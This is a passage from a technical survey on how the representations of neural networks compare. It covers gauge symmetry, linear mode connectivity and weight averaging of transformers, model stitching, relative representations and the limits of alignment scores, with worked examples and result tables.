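They then searched for the best possible rotation, which did far better than the original axes, and for this reason they call the axes "partially canonical". This second comparison is less informative when the target is the linguistic properties than when it is another model with hundreds of coordinates. There were only 23 properties and hundreds of axes, so a rotation could give nearly every property its own axis. The original axes would fall short of that standard even if training strongly favoured them.

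The preference for the original axes seems to come from training. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random seed, the advantage over rotated axes averaged 0.003 before training, which is not significantly different from zero, and 0.014 at the end. Most of the increase came after step 30,000 of 143,000. De Varda and colleagues suggest that Adam causes some stream coordinates to take most of their input from a few feed-forward neurons, and therefore to respond like those neurons. Repeating the experiment on models trained with OrthoAdam would test this explanation, since the advantage should disappear if it is right.

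### Why neurons might match

The original axes are much closer to the best rotation in vision and hearing networks than in language models. The argument about bends in a ReLU layer partly explains this, because it also applies to two separate networks. If an invertible matrix relates their ReLU layers exactly, the layers differ only in the order and scale of their neurons.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves a more general result of this kind for networks that are minimal solutions to hard tasks. If two such networks agree up to an affine map, their axes agree too. The theorem assumes this affine agreement without explaining why it would occur, and in real networks it is only approximate.

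The nonlinearity also cannot fully explain why networks favour particular axes. Robinson (2025) found units with brain-like specialisations in layers that have no nonlinear function at their output, and concluded that these specialisations depend on properties of training and not strictly on architecture. De Varda and colleagues found a slight preference for the axes of the residual stream, which also has no such function.

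### Averaging the weights

Instead of comparing hidden vectors, one can align the weights of two networks and average them. Let θ_A and θ_B be two parameterisations and L the loss. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line between them exceeds a weighted average of the losses at the ends:

max over λ of L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B).

If the barrier is close to zero, the networks are linearly mode connected.

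Gauge freedom can create a loss barrier between two networks that compute the same function. In the linear toy network, let θ_A have W₁ equal to the identity and w = (2, 3), and let θ_B have the opposite sign on all six weights. The signs cancel, so both networks compute 2x₁ + 3x₂. Halfway between them, every weight is zero, and so is the output. If the target is 2x₁ + 3x₂ and the inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected squared error at the midpoint is 2² + 3² = 13, compared with 0 at θ_A and θ_B. Flipping the signs of θ_B before averaging removes the barrier.

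In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that reordering the neurons would be enough to connect most networks trained by gradient descent. A year later Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa published *Git Re-Basin*, which includes a method for finding the ordering that makes the weights of two networks most similar. Another of their methods directly minimises the loss of the averaged network. It brought the barrier to zero for modified versions of ResNet, a standard image classifier.

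Transformers have a much larger symmetry group, so reordering neurons is not enough to align them. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) also rotate the residual stream. They first solve a Procrustes problem for the weights that read from and write to the stream, which gives one rotation for the whole model. They pair attention heads by comparing the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O, which do not depend on the arbitrary coordinates inside each head, and they reorder the feed-forward neurons. A further stage, called learned matching, uses gradient descent to adjust these transformations and reduce the loss of the averaged network.

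They tested this on small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, and on a six-layer version of GPT-2. The barriers were:

| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Matching activations | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Matching weights | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned, stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
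| Learned, stream rotated | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The last two rows bear on whether separately trained models share the axes of the stream. If they used the same axes in a different order, reordering the stream would work as well as rotating it. In GPT-2, reordering leaves a barrier almost four times as high as rotating does, though orderings are also harder to optimise, which may explain part of the difference. The rotation that best matched the weights looked random, with eigenvalues spread evenly around the unit circle, and learned matching changed it only slightly. This agrees with the small effect that de Varda and colleagues measured.

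### Position encoding and larger datasets

Theus and colleagues match heads by their products, without choosing coordinates inside each head. Tran, Bui and colleagues choose these coordinates because averaging W_Q and W_K separately gives a product that depends on the gauge. Without RoPE, their method searches over all invertible matrices for the one that brings one head's queries and keys closest to the other's. With RoPE, only a rotation and a scale in each plane remain free, so the search splits into a separate small problem for each plane.

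In a test of the method on small image and text classifiers, only the first attention layer was retrained from new random weights, and the results were compared. Pairing the heads without aligning their coordinates left 62% to 91% of the original loss barrier. The full method left about 7% to 12%.

The position encoding made only a slight difference in these experiments, although Tran, Bui and colleagues conclude that connectivity depends crucially on it. On CIFAR-10, the remaining barrier was 8.7% with absolute position encoding and 9.2% with RoPE. On a set of film reviews, it was 10.3% with absolute position encoding and 11.1% with RoPE. The reported standard errors or deviations are between 2 and 3 percentage points, so RoPE's smaller symmetry group does not seem to have made alignment much harder. This is perhaps unsurprising, since a smaller group also leaves fewer ways for two heads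 to differ by gauge alone.

The amount of retraining mattered more. The networks usually stayed connected when all the attention layers started from new weights, but when the whole model started from new weights, they were connected only on small datasets. Tran, Bui and colleagues found no connectivity on ImageNet or on three large text collections, including WikiText-103, for any ordering of the heads they tried.

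Such a failure is hard to interpret. The lowest barrier over all gauge choices is a property of the two orbits, but a search can give only an upper limit on it. Tran, Bui and colleagues point out that there is no general way to certify that an alignment is the best possible. Their alignment also leaves out rotations of the residual stream, which made a large difference in the experiments of Theus and colleagues.

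### Models with billions of parameters

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, combine rotations of the stream with coordinate changes inside the heads. They learn a transformation for each of the two models instead of transforming only one. This adds no freedom, because if the two streams are rotated by Q_A and Q_B, we can undo Q_A in both, which leaves the first model as it was and applies a single relative rotation to the second. Undoing Q_A doesn't change the function computed by any network on the line between the two models. Learning both transformations still lowered the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 0.18, so the benefit must come from easier optimisation.

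Li and Shen aligned pairs of publicly available models. In each Pythia pair, one model was trained on data with duplicate texts removed and the other on data that kept them. The 1.8-billion-parameter models were trained on entirely different datasets.

| Pair of models | Barrier before | Barrier after |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
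| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |
| Large vision transformer | 6.47 | 0.66 |

A barrier of 0.18 means that the worst model on the line has a perplexity about 20% higher than the original models. For OLMo-7B, the perplexity is more than four times as high. Scale alone does not explain the difference, because the largest Pythia models are about the same size.

These barriers probably make the models look more alike than they are. Li and Shen chose the transformations by minimising the loss of the averaged models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on other articles in it. The transformations cannot change the two original models, but they can fit the models in between to Wikipedia. They clearly did, since the original Pythia-6.9B models have perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0, while a mixture with 90% of one and 10% of the other has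 a perplexity of 9.7. The midpoint has a perplexity of 15.7, so the barrier is ln(15.7/9.7), or about 0.48, when measured from the best mixture instead of from the original models.

Li and Shen found similar results when they tested mixtures of the Pythia-1B models on questions they had not used for the alignment. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original model answered 83.9% correctly, the unaligned mixture 35.5% and the aligned mixture 64.4%. On PIQA, where guessing gives 50%, the figures were 71.0%, 54.4% and 56.4%. Li and Shen acknowledge the gap between the aligned mixture and the original model, and suggest that aligning on more data might narrow it.

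So gauge differences account for most, but not all, of the increase in loss from averaging, at least on text like that used for the alignment. The averaged model also lacks many of the original models' abilities.

### Stitching and translation

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's hidden vectors. The output of network A's early layers goes through a simple map S, usually a matrix, and then into the later layers of network B. Lenc and Vedaldi introduced the method in 2015. In *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021), Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak stitched together image classifiers trained in very different ways, for example with and without labels, and lost little accuracy.

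Researchers usually train S to make the stitched network do well on the task, which is a much weaker requirement than matching the hidden vectors. Suppose that B has the readout (2, 3) and A has the readout (1, 1). The stitched network reproduces A's output exactly if (2, 3)S = (1, 1). One solution is S = [[0.5, 0.5], [0, 0]], even though it maps all of A's hidden vectors onto a single line and may produce vectors that B itself never would. Similarly, a classifier with ten classes needs to map its inputs to only ten distinct hidden vectors, one for each class.

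It is therefore more informative to fit S to B's actual hidden vectors, or to use a method that needs no fitted map. Moschella and colleagues proposed one in *Relative Representations Enable Zero-Shot Latent Space Communication* (2022). They choose a set of anchor inputs and replace each hidden vector h by the list

(cos(h, h₁), …, cos(h, h_m)),

where h₁ to h_m are the hidden vectors for the anchors in the same network. Rotating or uniformly scaling the hidden space leaves the list unchanged. If two networks differ only in these ways, a classifier trained on lists from one will work on lists from the other.

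The lists change under other invertible maps, as cosines generally do, unless one first whitens each network's vectors. Successful transfer between unwhitened lists is therefore evidence that the two networks share angles, not just information up to an invertible map.

Both methods need inputs shared by the two networks. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025), Jha, Zhang and colleagues removed this requirement for text embedding models, which turn a whole passage into a single vector. They had a separate collection of vectors from each of two models, with no information about which vectors corresponded. They trained small networks to translate between the two spaces so that translated vectors had the same distribution as real ones, and so that translating a vector there and back returned the original. The translated vectors were close to those the second model produces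 for the same texts.

Like independent component analysis, this method would fail if the vectors had a Gaussian distribution. It can succeed only if both sets of vectors depart from a Gaussian in similar ways. Because it uses no matching pairs, it can't succeed by memorising them, so its success is stronger evidence of shared structure than a good fit on paired data. It does not show where that structure comes from, which may be the training, since embedding models tend to be trained with similar objectives on similar texts.

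### From alignment to shared concepts

Two networks can align well under a linear map even if neither has learned anything. If the first layers of two untrained networks are random invertible matrices, so that h = Wx and h′ = W′x, then h′ = W′W⁻¹h for every input, and every canonical correlation is 1. They align perfectly because both layers preserve the input up to an invertible linear map. An alignment score for trained networks is therefore hard to interpret without the corresponding score for untrained ones.

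A flexible map can mislead a comparison even when there is a large amount of data. *Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) examined the common practice of fitting a linear transformation to a network's features before comparing them with human behaviour. The best-fitting network was sometimes the wrong one, mainly because the transformation had changed the geometry of its features.

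Prince (2024), in *A Case for Sparse Positive Alignment of Neural Systems*, reports a similar problem with predicting brain activity. In a case study of responses to faces and scenes, standard regression did not distinguish networks whose units were tuned like the brain's from networks whose units were not. Prince recommends maps with few weights, all of them positive. This restriction moves the allowed maps from GL(d) towards reordering and positive scaling. A good fit is harder to reach with such a map, so it is stronger evidence that the units are tuned alike.

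Restricting the map does not remove confounds in the data. If formal texts are usually long, even neuron matching may pair a neuron that responds to formality with one that responds to length.

*Representation Biases: Variance Is Not Always a Good Proxy for Importance* offers two explanations for the alignment often found between networks. Networks may mainly converge on the easiest features, which dominate the hidden vectors whether or not they matter most for the computation. Or real constraints may limit what learning systems can arrive at, for instance because only some solutions are efficient. An overall alignment score cannot distinguish between these explanations. Results for individual features can help, but they are mixed. A sentiment probe transferred almost intact from Qwen to Mistral through a linear map, but a jailbreaking probe did not. Dictionaries trained on the same network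 from different seeds share only some of their latents.

Interventions would test the claim more directly. If h′ ≈ Dh and adding a vector v to the first network's hidden vectors makes its output more formal, then adding Dv to the second network's hidden vectors should have the same effect. A good fit does not guarantee this, because D is fitted only to hidden vectors that arise without intervention. The data barely constrain D along directions in which those vectors hardly vary, so D can map ordinary hidden vectors well and still send v to a direction that does not affect the second network's output.
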